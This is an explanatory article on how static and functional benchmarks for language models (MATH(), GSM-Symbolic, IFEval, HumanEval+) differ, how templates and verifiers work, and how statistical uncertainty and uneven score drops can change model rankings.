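# Static and functional benchmarks for language models, and why they can rank models differently

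## Scores, rankings and two ways to build a benchmark

A benchmark for language models is a standard set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. Developers run their models on it and publish the scores, which other people use to judge how capable a model is and which of several models is best. Most well-known benchmarks are static, meaning that their questions and reference answers are fixed. A functional benchmark generates fresh questions from templates, runs a program to check whether the model did what the prompt required, or does both.

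Researchers who replace a static benchmark with a functional one often report lower scores, and some also report that the models' ranking changed. These findings matter for different decisions. Lower scores may mean that the static test overstated the models' ability. Choosing between models depends on their ranking, which can change even if no scores fall.

### From a question to a ranking

The smallest unit of a benchmark is the item, which is one question and, in a static benchmark, its reference answer. One multiple-choice item in MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) reads: "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the reference answer is B, 76, because the list includes both 25 and 100. An arithmetic item from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, has no answer options. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and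 shares them equally among 16 people, and the question is how many each person gets. The answer is 6, because the four batches make 96 cookies and 96 divided by 16 is 6.

A harness is the code and settings that present benchmark items to a model and turn its output into a score. For MMLU, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, placed up to five solved examples before each question and ended the prompt with the word "Answer". They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the most probable letter as its choice. This method, called likelihood scoring, doesn't require the model to write out an answer. For GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, let the model write a full solution but compared only the final number with the reference,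 so a muddled solution gets full credit if its final number is correct.

The scorer is the part of the harness that decides whether an output is right, usually by awarding 1 or 0 per item. The average over all items is the model's score, and sorting the models by score gives the ranking. Small changes in how the harness formats the prompt can change that ranking. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could put any of the models they compared at the top of MMLU by changing the one character that separates the solved examples in the prompt.

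Four static benchmarks come up again and again in this field:

- MMLU tests knowledge and problem solving with 14,079 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.
- GSM8K tests arithmetic reasoning with word problems that take two to eight steps, 1,319 of them in the test set.
- MATH, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, tests harder mathematics with 5,000 problems from high-school competitions.
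- Belebele, by Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *The Belebele Benchmark*, tests reading comprehension in 122 language variants, with the same 900 four-option questions in each.

All four are old for this field. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, and no model in the original MATH experiments scored above 6.9%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several models now score above 90% on MMLU. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a saturated legacy benchmark. The old tests still matter for the comparison with functional benchmarks because researchers built several of the functional ones by rewriting them.

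### Fixed or generated, compared or checked

The word "functional" has two meanings here. In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, Annarose M B and colleagues (2024) used it in the programmer's sense. They rewrote MATH problems as small computer functions that fill in new values and compute the new answer. Running all the functions with one random seed produces a snapshot, a complete set of new questions that can replace the old set.

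Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, also define functional ability in terms of performance, as the robust execution of a prompt. They group two rather different benchmarks under this heading. GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), generates arithmetic questions from GSM8K items and compares the model's answer with a computed one. IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, has a fixed set of 541 prompts, just as MMLU has a fixed set of questions, and runs programs to check whether a response obeys instructions about length, format or wording.

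Benchmarks can differ in two independent ways. Their questions can come from a fixed list or a generator, and their scoring can compare the output with an answer or check it for some required behaviour. All four combinations exist. Reasoning Gym, for example, combines generated questions with checked outputs. It is a library of more than 100 task generators with matching verifiers, and it serves for training as well as testing (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, *REASONING GYM*, 2025).

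| | Output compared with an answer | Output checked by a program |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed questions** | GSM8K: Beth's cookies, reference answer 6 | IFEval: a fixed prompt demands at least 25 sentences, and a program counts them |
| **Generated questions** | GSM-Symbolic: a familiar story with new names and numbers, and a newly computed answer | Reasoning Gym: a new puzzle at each run, and a verifier that judges the proposed solution |

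Checking is necessary when many different outputs are right. For example, no single reference text could represent every correct response to "write 450 to 500 words". *ReSyn* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning problems, many of which have several valid solutions, and pairs each question with a verifier instead of a reference answer. The two columns can overlap, though. In one environment from *RLVE* (2025), a generator produces a list of numbers and a verifier checks whether the model has sorted it. Comparing the output with the sorted list would give the same verdict, because a list has only one ascending order.

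Fresh questions and programs that check behaviour address different weaknesses of static tests. Fresh questions make memorised answers useless, which protects against contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. A program that checks behaviour makes it possible to test tasks that have no answer key, but it does not protect against contamination if the prompts stay fixed.

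How to interpret a drop in score between two benchmarks depends on what differs between them. The GSM-Symbolic versions of GSM8K items change little except names and numbers, provided the harness stays the same. Belebele and IFEval differ in task, output format and scorer, so if a model scores 90% on one and 75% on the other, memorised answers are only one of several possible explanations.

### How precise a score is

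Before reading anything into a difference between scores, one has to know how far a score can wander by luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions of the same kind. The score on the draw then estimates the score on the pool. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, and each counts as simply right or wrong, the standard error of its score is

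SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The sizes below are those of M-GSM (a multilingual version of GSM8K with 250 questions per language), Belebele in one language, and the MATH test set. All figures are in percentage points.

| Independent questions | Standard error at a score of 50% | Standard error at a score of 80% | 95% interval at a score of 80% |
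|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.2 | 2.5 | ±5.0 |
| 900 | 1.7 | 1.3 | ±2.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 0.6 | ±1.1 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The formula also reproduces published figures. Stojanovski and colleagues report a standard error of 1.16 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which scored 77.1% on GSM8K, and the formula gives the same value for that score on 1,319 questions.

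The assumption that questions are independent can fail. Belebele's 900 questions are based on 488 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may well miss both questions about it. The problem is larger in GSM-Symbolic, whose 5,000 questions come from 100 templates with 50 variants each. A model that cannot handle one variant will often fail others from the same template. Cobbe and colleagues avoided problems that share a template when they assembled GSM8K. In the extreme case, a model gets either all the variants of a template right or none, so each template counts as a single observation and the standard error at 80% accuracy is 4.0 points instead of 0.6. The real value lies somewhere between, and a clustered standard error estimates it by accounting for the correlation within groups. Miller computed both kinds of standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage,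 and got 1.34 points with clustering and 0.44 without.

When two models are compared, both scores are uncertain. If their errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is the square root of SE_A² + SE_B². For two models that score near 80% on 250 questions, this is 3.6 points, so a lead must reach about 7 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. This formula overstates the error when both models answer the same questions, since they tend to get the same ones wrong. Miller therefore recommends analyzing the difference on each question. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the necessary lead falls to about 5 points.

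Many published leads are smaller than that. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such tests, includes a re-analysis of one public comparison of models, which found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, meaning that the scores no longer reliably separate the top models. The exact share depends on their cautious choice to replace *n* in the formula with its square root, so that 900 questions count as only 30. When they used the full *n*, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed at the same saturation level, out of five, although the order from least to most saturated remained much the same.

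### When the order changes

Rank correlation puts a number on how far two orderings of the same models agree. Kendall's tau, a common version, works by counting pairs. Take every possible pair of models and see which of the two is ahead on each test. The pair agrees if the same model leads both times and disagrees if the lead changes hands. With *m* models there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, and if there are no ties,

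tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Six models form 15 pairs, so if two neighbours swap places, 14 pairs keep their order and one reverses, which gives a tau of (14 − 1)/15, or about 0.87. Tau ignores the size of score differences, so swapping neighbours half a point apart lowers it as much as swapping neighbours 20 points apart.

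What has to happen for a pair to swap? Suppose model A leads model B by *d* points on the static test. Call a model's static score minus its functional score its static-functional gap, and write *g*_A and *g*_B for the gaps of the two models. Each functional score is the static score minus the gap, so A's lead on the functional test is

*d* − (*g*_A − *g*_B)

The order reverses only when *g*_A − *g*_B is greater than *d*, meaning that A's gap exceeds B's by more than A's original lead. Any loss that the two models share cancels out.

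Four invented models show the condition at work. In both functional columns the average fall is 10 points.

| Model | Static score | Functional score, equal falls | Functional score, unequal falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 76 (−10) | 74 (−12) |
| B | 82 | 72 (−10) | 77 (−5) |
| C | 75 | 65 (−10) | 65 (−10) |
| D | 60 | 50 (−10) | 47 (−13) |

When all scores fall by the same amount, the leads don't change and tau is 1. When the falls are unequal, A loses 7 points more than B, which is more than its 4-point lead, so B moves to the top. A also loses 2 points more than C but stays ahead because it led by 11. Five pairs of models keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The average drop is 10 points in both columns, so it doesn't show whether the ranking changed.

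The order can also hold when scores fall by different amounts. If every model loses a quarter of its score, a model at 80% drops by 20 points and one at 40% drops by 10, but the stronger model stays ahead. The "reasoning gap" of Srivastava and colleagues is a relative drop of this kind, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%, not 20 points. The condition above uses points, so relative drops have to be converted first.

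Two models swap ranks in the English results of Ojewale and colleagues. On M-GSM, Cohere's Aya-23-35B scored 66.8% and Google's Gemma-2-9B-it 66.4%. On the functional counterpart, which extends GSM-Symbolic to other languages, Aya scored 56.0% and Gemma 77.0%. Aya's gap (static minus functional) is 10.8 points, and Gemma's is −10.6 because it did better on the functional test. The ranking reverses because the gaps differ by 21.4 points, far more than Aya's 0.4-point lead on M-GSM.

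That lead, however, is only one question out of 250, too small to separate Aya from Gemma. The 21-point lead on the functional test is much firmer. It comes from a sample of 500 questions built from 100 templates, and even if each template counts as only one observation, the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points. The number and format of the solved examples also differed between the two tests, so the new questions may not be the only reason the results differ.

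Chance can also reverse a ranking, because a functional test with new questions draws a new sample from the pool. If two models with true scores of 82% and 78% answer 250 independent questions, the weaker one will finish ahead in about 13% of draws if their errors are unrelated, and in about 6% if their results correlate at 0.5. Such reversals are common near the top of a saturated benchmark, where leads are often a point or less.

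Models also differ systematically in how much their scores drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues found a negligible drop from GSM8K to GSM-Symbolic for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, and a clearly larger one for Gemma2-9B and Phi-3.5. Such uneven drops can reorder models that had similar scores on the original benchmark while leaving a wide lead in place.

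## How templates turn one question into many

A template is a question with slots for names and numbers, plus a rule that computes the right answer from the values filled in. Writing one takes care because every combination of values has to produce a sensible question and a correct answer. A model may score lower on these variants than on the static test because it memorised the original questions, but the variants may also be harder, the template may contain a mistake, or the scoring rule may be stricter than the static test's.

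### A competition problem as three functions

Srivastava and colleagues named their rewritten version of MATH "MATH()", with the brackets that programmers put after the name of a function. For each problem they wrote three short pieces of code by hand:

- *inputs* takes a random seed and draws the values, within limits meant to keep the problem sensible.
- *problem* puts the values into the text of the question.
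- *solution* computes the answer from the same values.

One of the original questions, from the counting and probability part of MATH, is how likely it is that the two E's are not next to each other when the letters of SIXTEEN are arranged at random. In a word of *n* letters, the two E's can occupy *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different pairs of positions, of which *n* − 1 are adjacent. The E's are therefore together with probability 2/*n* and apart with probability (*n* − 2)/*n*. SIXTEEN has seven letters, so the answer is 5/7.

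For this problem, *inputs* picks a word length between 6 and 16, puts "EE" at a random position and fills the remaining places with random letters other than E. One possible result is the ten-letter string KEEPXWQRTN. The *problem* function then replaces SIXTEEN with this string, and *solution* computes (10 − 2)/10 and reduces it to 4/5. The answer depends only on the string's length, so the template can produce a huge number of strings but at most eleven different answers, and any seven-letter string has the original answer of 5/7.

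The seed makes each draw repeatable. Srivastava and colleagues derived it from the name of a month and the text of the original problem, so each problem has one variant each for October, November and December 2023. They published these three snapshots but kept the code private. Anyone with the code could generate unlimited practice questions for the test.

Srivastava and colleagues rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 MATH problems, or 41.2%. The selection was meant to cover every problem that at least one of their models solved in its original form. Leaving out the rest doesn't affect the scores, because their scoring rule gives a model no credit for a problem if it fails the original. Some of the selected problems stayed unchanged because they were already as general as possible or because only one formulation worked. Mathematics and programming suit this kind of rewriting best. The researchers considered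 tests of common sense, world knowledge and reading comprehension poor candidates.

### All four versions or nothing

In MATH(), a problem counts as solved only if the model gets the original and all three snapshots right. The share of problems that pass is the model's functional accuracy. The reasoning gap is the relative drop from static to functional accuracy:

reasoning gap = (static accuracy − functional accuracy) / static accuracy

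GPT-4 solved the SIXTEEN problem and one of its three variants. The problem therefore adds one to GPT-4's static count and nothing to its functional count.

The published results date from early 2024, so they are of historical interest only. GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the 5,000 original problems (26.0%), and 541 (10.8%) passed the stricter rule. Its reasoning gap, the share of its original successes that it lost under that rule, was 58.35%, the smallest of any model in the comparison. The largest was 80.31%. The static score is low partly because the prompts contained a few solved examples but did not ask for step-by-step working. Claude 2.1 and the Mistral models tended to write out their steps anyway, which the harness handled badly. Srivastava and colleagues expected better prompting to shrink the gap.

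GPT-4's figure also includes problems that never changed. Of the 541 that passed, 239 could not be varied, so their "variants" repeated the original text and could not reveal a gap. Without them, GPT-4 solved 1,060 originals and got all the variants right for 302, which makes the gap 758/1,060, or about 71.5%. Most of the 302 were easy. The team rated 224 of them as unsurprising successes and 15 as very surprising, and simple calculation was by far the most common skill they required.

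### Does the gap measure memorisation?

Srivastava and colleagues describe the gap as a scale from true reasoning at 0 to full memorisation at 100. They argue that a model is very unlikely to solve the original and three variants by accident. That is a good reason to think that a model that passes all four has a working method, but a model that fails one hasn't necessarily memorised the original.

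Three invented models show the difficulty:

- Model A solves any version of any problem with probability 0.8, independently each time.
- Model B always solves the same 78% of problems, in every version, and never solves the others.
- Model C solves every version of 41% of the problems and has memorised the original answers to another 39%.

| Model | Static score | All four versions right | Average over the variants | Reasoning gap |
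|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 41 | 80 | 49% |
| B | 78 | 78 | 78 | 0% |
| C | 80 | 41 | 41 | 49% |

Model A gets all four versions right with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. It leads B by 80 to 78 on the static test but trails by 41 to 78 under the all-snapshots rule, although neither model has memorised anything. The ranking reverses because the rule measures consistency, which may be what a user needs, but A's inconsistency is not evidence of memorisation. Averaging over the variants restores the static order of A and B. It also distinguishes A from C, which the static score, the functional score and the reasoning gap do not.

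The gap also depends on the number of snapshots. If a model solves every version of every problem with probability *p*, its gap after *k* snapshots is 1 − *p*^*k*. For A that is 20% after one snapshot, 36% after two, 49% after three and 89% after ten. Weaker models have larger gaps because their *p* is lower. With three snapshots, the gap is 27% at *p* = 0.9 and 88% at *p* = 0.5. Srivastava and colleagues found that the gap grew with the difficulty of the problems. They took this as a sign that models rely more on memory when problems are hard, but ordinary errors would produce the same trend.

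The all-snapshots rule can only remove successes, so the gap can never be negative. A model that fails an original question through bad luck gets no credit for solving all its variants. When scores are averaged instead, the functional score can be higher or lower than the static one, which is how Gemma-2-9B-it could score higher on the functional arithmetic test.

The real models behaved much more like C than A. Their gaps were already close to the final value after one snapshot, rose slightly with the second and barely changed with the third. If a model made independent errors at the same rate on every problem, its gap would have kept climbing. With C, a single snapshot is enough to expose every memorised answer.

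But a model that has memorised nothing can show a similar gap. Suppose a model always solves 500 of the 5,000 problems and has a one-in-ten chance of solving any version of each of the others. On average it solves 950 originals, 450 of them by luck. About 545 problems still count after one snapshot and about 500 after three, so the gap is 43% after one and 47% after three. An average over variants of all 5,000 problems would distinguish this model from C, because this model would still solve about 950. That average can't be calculated from MATH(), which has no variants of the 2,940 problems it leaves out.

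Individual problems give more specific clues. One asks for the smallest *n* at which two consecutive values of Euler's polynomial *n*² − *n* + 41, famous for producing many primes, share a factor greater than 1. The answer is 41. Some models solved the original problem, but none solved its variants. For instance, replacing 41 with 35 changes the answer to 5, which someone who only associates the polynomial with 41 won't find. Recall plausibly explains the correct answers to the original, although the variants also require fairly advanced reasoning.

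Srivastava and colleagues also found models that reproduced flawed reference answers. For the equation √(3*x* + 6) = *x* + 2, the reference lists only *x* = 1, although *x* = −2 is also a solution. The models' answers no longer matched the flawed references in corrected variants. This is weaker evidence of memorization than it may seem, because a person solving the equation by hand could easily miss the second solution.

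In other cases the template may be at fault. One original question describes two spinners, the first with four equal sections and the second with five, and asks for the probability that the product of the two numbers spun is even and has two digits. GPT-4 solved it but answered "NO SOLUTION" to all three variants, as the instructions told it to do when it didn't know. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that its success on the original was spurious. However, their code can add up to five extra labels to the first spinner while the question still describes four sections. One label can have five digits even when most have only one, and the product the question asks about can have as many as ten. The code can therefore produce some questions that contradict themselves and others that require a lot of long multiplication.

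The team acknowledged that the generator occasionally produces numbers too large for a fair test, and knew that their scorer rejected some correct outputs, such as "9 choose 2" in place of its value. Because a model must get all four versions right to receive credit for a problem, either fault in a single version can make it fail the whole problem.

### Value ranges, conditions and details that should not matter

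GSM-Symbolic works on the same principle but starts from easier questions and scores them by averaging. In one GSM8K question, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. How many balls were in the tube? The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned this question into a template with the slots below. The last column shows one set of allowed values.

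| Slot | Original | Permitted values | Possible variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Sophie | a list of names | Maya |
| Relative | nephew | nephew, cousin, brother | cousin |
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 | 40 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 | 25 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 | 17 |
| Total | 62 | 100 to 500 | 175 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 | 93 |

The template also includes the condition that the blocks, animals, rings and balls must sum to the total, because most combinations drawn at random from the ranges would not. Only combinations that meet this condition become questions.

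A common condition in GSM-Symbolic is divisibility, which keeps the answer a whole number. A template for Beth's cookies would need this condition. Five batches instead of four make 120 cookies, which is 7.5 each for 16 people, so the condition would reject that combination. It would accept five batches and 15 people, who get 8 each.

The numbers determine the answer, while the name and the relative should have no effect on it. Ojewale and colleagues call the first kind of element a variable and the second a distractor. In their example, Sally buys 2 red apples and 3 green ones, and the question is how much fruit she bought. The two quantities are variables, the name and the colours are distractors, and the answer rule adds the quantities. By the same division, the length of the word in MATH() is a variable and the random letters around the two E's are distractors. Separating variables from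 distractors lets researchers change only the names or only the numbers and see which change affects the scores, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did.

Templates need testing like any other code. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked automatically that no original value remained in the template text, that the original values met every condition, and that the answer rule reproduced the original answer. They also read ten random variants of each template. After evaluating the models, they reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

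Such checks can miss problems in a template. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that the toy template can't generate the question it came from. The original numbers add up to 62, as the condition requires, but that total and the answer, 14, are both below their permitted ranges. The post proposes totals from 10 to 100 and answers from 4 to 40 instead. Mirzadeh and colleagues explain that they widened the ranges somewhat because conditions eliminate many combinations and each template still had to yield enough questions. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, so memorisation isn't the only possible cause of lower scores.

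*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) extended the 100 templates to 15 languages and tightened the checks. Its software stores the original value in each slot as its default. In a sample template on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, a car travels at "{speed,60}" miles per hour for "{hours,3}" hours. An automated test fills every template with its defaults and compares the result with the original question.

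The team also had Claude Opus 4.8 answer 20 variants of each template and reviewed those it got wrong. One question asked how much more likely a die is to show a number above 3 than to show two even numbers in a row. The probabilities are 50% and 25%, so the answer could be 25 percentage points or a ratio. The team reworded the question to ask for percentage points. Otherwise, every variant would have had the same ambiguity.

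### Why 5,000 variants are not 5,000 questions

A model's results on the 50 variants of a GSM-Symbolic template tend to be similar, so each additional variant adds less information than a new problem would.

The design effect measures how much less. Let *m* be the number of variants per template and *r* the correlation between a model's results on two variants of the same template. The variance of the model's score is then larger than it would be for independent questions by the factor

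design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

The term *m* − 1 appears because each answer is correlated with the *m* − 1 others from its template. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

With 50 variants per template and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.4 = 20.6, so the 5,000 variants give about as much precision as 243 independent questions. The table shows how the result depends on the correlation, with standard errors in percentage points for a score of 80%.

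| Correlation within a template | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 847 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 20.6 | 243 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 4.0 |

A correlation near 0.4 between variants of the same template is realistic. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that, with 20 variants per template, 93% of the variance between template averages came from real differences between the templates and 7% from the random choice of variants. That implies a correlation of about 0.40.

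The GSM-Symbolic results allow a separate estimate. Mirzadeh and colleagues divided the variants into 50 sets, each with one variant of every template. Gemma2-9B-it's scores on these sets averaged 79.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. If every question had the same 79.1% chance of a correct answer, the standard deviation would be 4.1 points. The actual figure is smaller because each set contains the same mix of easy and hard templates. Comparing the two variances gives a correlation of 1 − (3.0/4.1)², or about 0.46.

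Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that scores varied between sets that differ only in names and numbers. A post in ICLR Blogposts disagrees, arguing that some variation is expected because a model that makes occasional arithmetic mistakes will make them on different questions in different sets. The post also found that scores varied less than they would if the answers were independent, and suggests this is likely because answers to questions from the same template are correlated.

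The design effect matters when the score is meant to describe performance on grade-school word problems in general, not just on these 100 templates. The average over 50 sets precisely measures how Gemma2-9B-it does on the templates themselves, with a standard error of about 0.4 points, but its value as a general measure is limited by the sample of templates. The 1,319 separate questions in the GSM8K test set are more informative for that purpose than 5,000 variants of 100 templates. At a score of 80%, the standard error is 1.1 points for the GSM8K questions and 2.6 for the variants, although contamination can bias the GSM8K score.

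Comparing a model's score on the original 100 questions with its average on the variants is also imprecise, because each template has only one original question. Both scores use the same templates, so differences in difficulty between templates largely cancel out, but the static score is still about as uncertain as the score on any single set of variants. For Gemma2-9B-it, that uncertainty is roughly 3 points, and adding variants can't reduce it.

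Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which treats the score on the originals as exact and only the 50 set scores as uncertain. Under that test, a one-point difference would count as significant for Gemma2-9B-it. A post in ICLR Blogposts argues for a test that treats both the originals and the 50 sets as samples. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues kept their own test but accepted that their results would not be significant under the other test's assumptions.

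Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 open-weight models and accounted for the dependence by fitting a regression that gives each template its own baseline difficulty. To estimate how much the result could vary by chance, they resampled whole templates, rather than individual answers, 2,000 times. When each model was tested separately, eight of the 20 showed a significant change between the originals and the variants.

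### How many templates a ranking needs

Enevoldsen and colleagues also examined how many templates an evaluation needs. They drew smaller selections from their 100 templates and measured how closely each selection's ranking of the models matched the ranking on all 100. They also measured the standard error of one model's score in one language for each selection.

| Templates | Rank correlation with the full ordering | Standard error (points) |
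|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 7.26 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 5.13 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 3.24 |
| 100 | 1 (by construction) | 2.29 |

Ten templates reproduce the full ordering with a rank correlation of 0.96, even though each score has a standard error of more than 7 points. The ordering can hold despite these errors because the models differ so much in ability. The researchers chose families that come in a wide range of sizes, and an error of several points rarely puts a small, weak model ahead of a large, strong one. All the models also answer the same templates, so an unusually hard selection lowers every model's score and leaves much of the order intact.

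The value of 0.96 is also somewhat inflated, because the ten templates are among the hundred that define the full ordering. Comparing them with a fresh set of 100 templates would be a stricter test. Even when the correlation across dozens of models is high, two models next to each other in the ranking can swap places, because a single swap changes the correlation very little.

The standard error is more useful for choosing between two close models. Even with all 100 templates, it is 2.29 points. If the two models' errors are unrelated, one must lead the other by about 6.3 points for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, because the same templates are hard for both, a lead of about 4.5 points is enough.

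More variants per template would hardly reduce the standard error. Going from 5 variants to 10 reduced it by 6%, and going from 10 to 20 reduced it by another 3%. Even unlimited variants would reduce it by at most a further 3.4%. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of templates, so halving it would take four times as many templates, or about 400.

With twenty variants each, the 100 templates gave the same precision as about 213 original questions with one version each. Generating variants takes almost no effort, while for every new template a person has to choose the slots, set the ranges and conditions, and check the results. Enevoldsen and colleagues note that extra variants would be more useful if the generator also changed the structure of a problem, for example by adding a step, instead of only its names, numbers and setting.

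## How programs check what a model does

MATH() and GSM-Symbolic use templates to change the questions but leave the scoring largely unchanged. A verifier is a program that decides whether an output meets a stated requirement. Researchers can make the verifier stricter while keeping the questions fixed, then see how this affects scores and rankings.

IFEval, HumanEval and tau-bench represent the main kinds of verifier. HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems, and its harness runs the code the model writes. Tau-bench uses simulated customer service to test AI agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. Its name is short for "tool-agent-user" and is unrelated to Kendall's tau.

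| Benchmark | Input to the verifier | Check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | The text of a response | One small program per instruction, such as a word counter | Followed or not followed, for each instruction |
| HumanEval | A function written by the model | Run the function on test inputs and compare the results with the expected ones | Solved only if every test passes |
| Tau-bench | The database after a conversation, and the agent's messages | Compare the database with the correct final state and search the messages for required facts | 1 if both are right, otherwise 0 |

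### Instructions about form

Zhou and colleagues built IFEval from instructions that a simple program can judge. A ban on commas qualifies, but "write with a funny tone" doesn't, because readers may disagree about what is funny. The benchmark's 25 types of instruction cover keywords, length, language, letter case, punctuation and layout. To make the prompts, the researchers attached one to three random instructions to an ordinary request. Some combinations were impossible, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so the researchers used a language model to find and remove illogical prompts. They then had a model rephrase the rest and edited the results by hand.

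The verifier checks only whether a response follows instructions such as word limits. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The verifier only counts the words, so a short answer that names the wrong person passes.

Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it, so it can reject a response that most readers would accept. For example, a model told to end an email with a certain phrase may put the phrase in bold, which adds asterisks after the last word. Loose scoring also checks copies of the response with the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed. This gives eight versions, including the original, and an instruction counts as followed if any version passes.

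Accuracy under either rule can be measured in two ways. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions that the model followed. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. The two rules and two measures produce four scores.

In an invented example, a prompt asks for a lunch invitation that has at least 50 words, contains no commas and ends with the exact phrase "See you on Friday". The model opens with "Sure, here it is:", writes the invitation without commas and puts the final phrase in bold. The whole response has 52 words.

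| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| No commas | Fails, because of the comma after "Sure" | Passes without the first line |
| At least 50 words | Passes | Passes |
| Ends with the phrase | Fails, because asterisks follow it | Passes without the asterisks |
| **Instruction-level result** | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| **Prompt-level result** | 0 | 1 |

Loose scoring is too lenient here. Removing the first line removes the comma but also four words, leaving only 48. No single version of the response follows all three instructions, but the prompt passes because each instruction can be met by a different version. Zhou and colleagues knew that loose scoring would let some failures through, especially on word counts, and offered it as a complement to strict scoring.

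Their results from 2023 show how much the choice of score matters. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Prompt-level strict | Prompt-level loose | Instruction-level strict | Instruction-level loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9 | 79.3 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1 | 47.0 | 55.8 | 59.1 |

GPT-4's score for the same responses ranges from 76.9% to 85.4% across the four accuracy measures, and the range for PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, is 16 points. An "IFEval score" is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher specifies the measure. If one developer reports prompt-level strict accuracy and another reports instruction-level loose accuracy, the weaker model can easily appear stronger. Ojewale and colleagues computed all four measures for their translated version of IFEval, which keeps 371 of the 541 prompts.

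### Running the code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark that runs the model's code, because two programs can look completely different and do the same job. In each of its 164 problems, the model receives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and writes the rest. The benchmark runs the finished function in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm. Unit tests then give the function inputs and check the results. If any test fails, the problem counts as unsolved.

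Passing the tests shows only that a function works on the inputs they use. HumanEval has 9.6 tests per problem on average, and Liu, Xia and colleagues found in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) that many wrong programs pass them. One problem asks for the elements common to two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function sorted them correctly, but its last line converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The function still passed the original tests because their results, such as 2, 3, 4, happen to come out of the set in ascending order. When both lists contain 6, 8 and 1, it returns 8, 1, 6.

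Liu and colleagues developed a tool called EvalPlus that adds tests to existing problems. It works in four steps:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some of the existing tests, then proposes new inputs, about 30 per problem.
2. A program makes up to 1,000 more by altering these inputs according to their type. It might add 1 to a number, repeat an item in a list or delete part of a string.
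3. The tool discards inputs that the function was never meant to handle, using conditions that the researchers wrote by hand for 83 of the problems.
4. The harness runs the model's function and the reference solution on every remaining input. If their results differ, the model's function fails.

The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem. It keeps the original 164 problems, but the team rewrote the reference solutions after finding defects in 18 of them. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved when it wrote one solution per problem with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token.

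| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Fall in points | Solutions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 12.2 | 20 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 9.8 | 16 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 | 8.6 | 14 |
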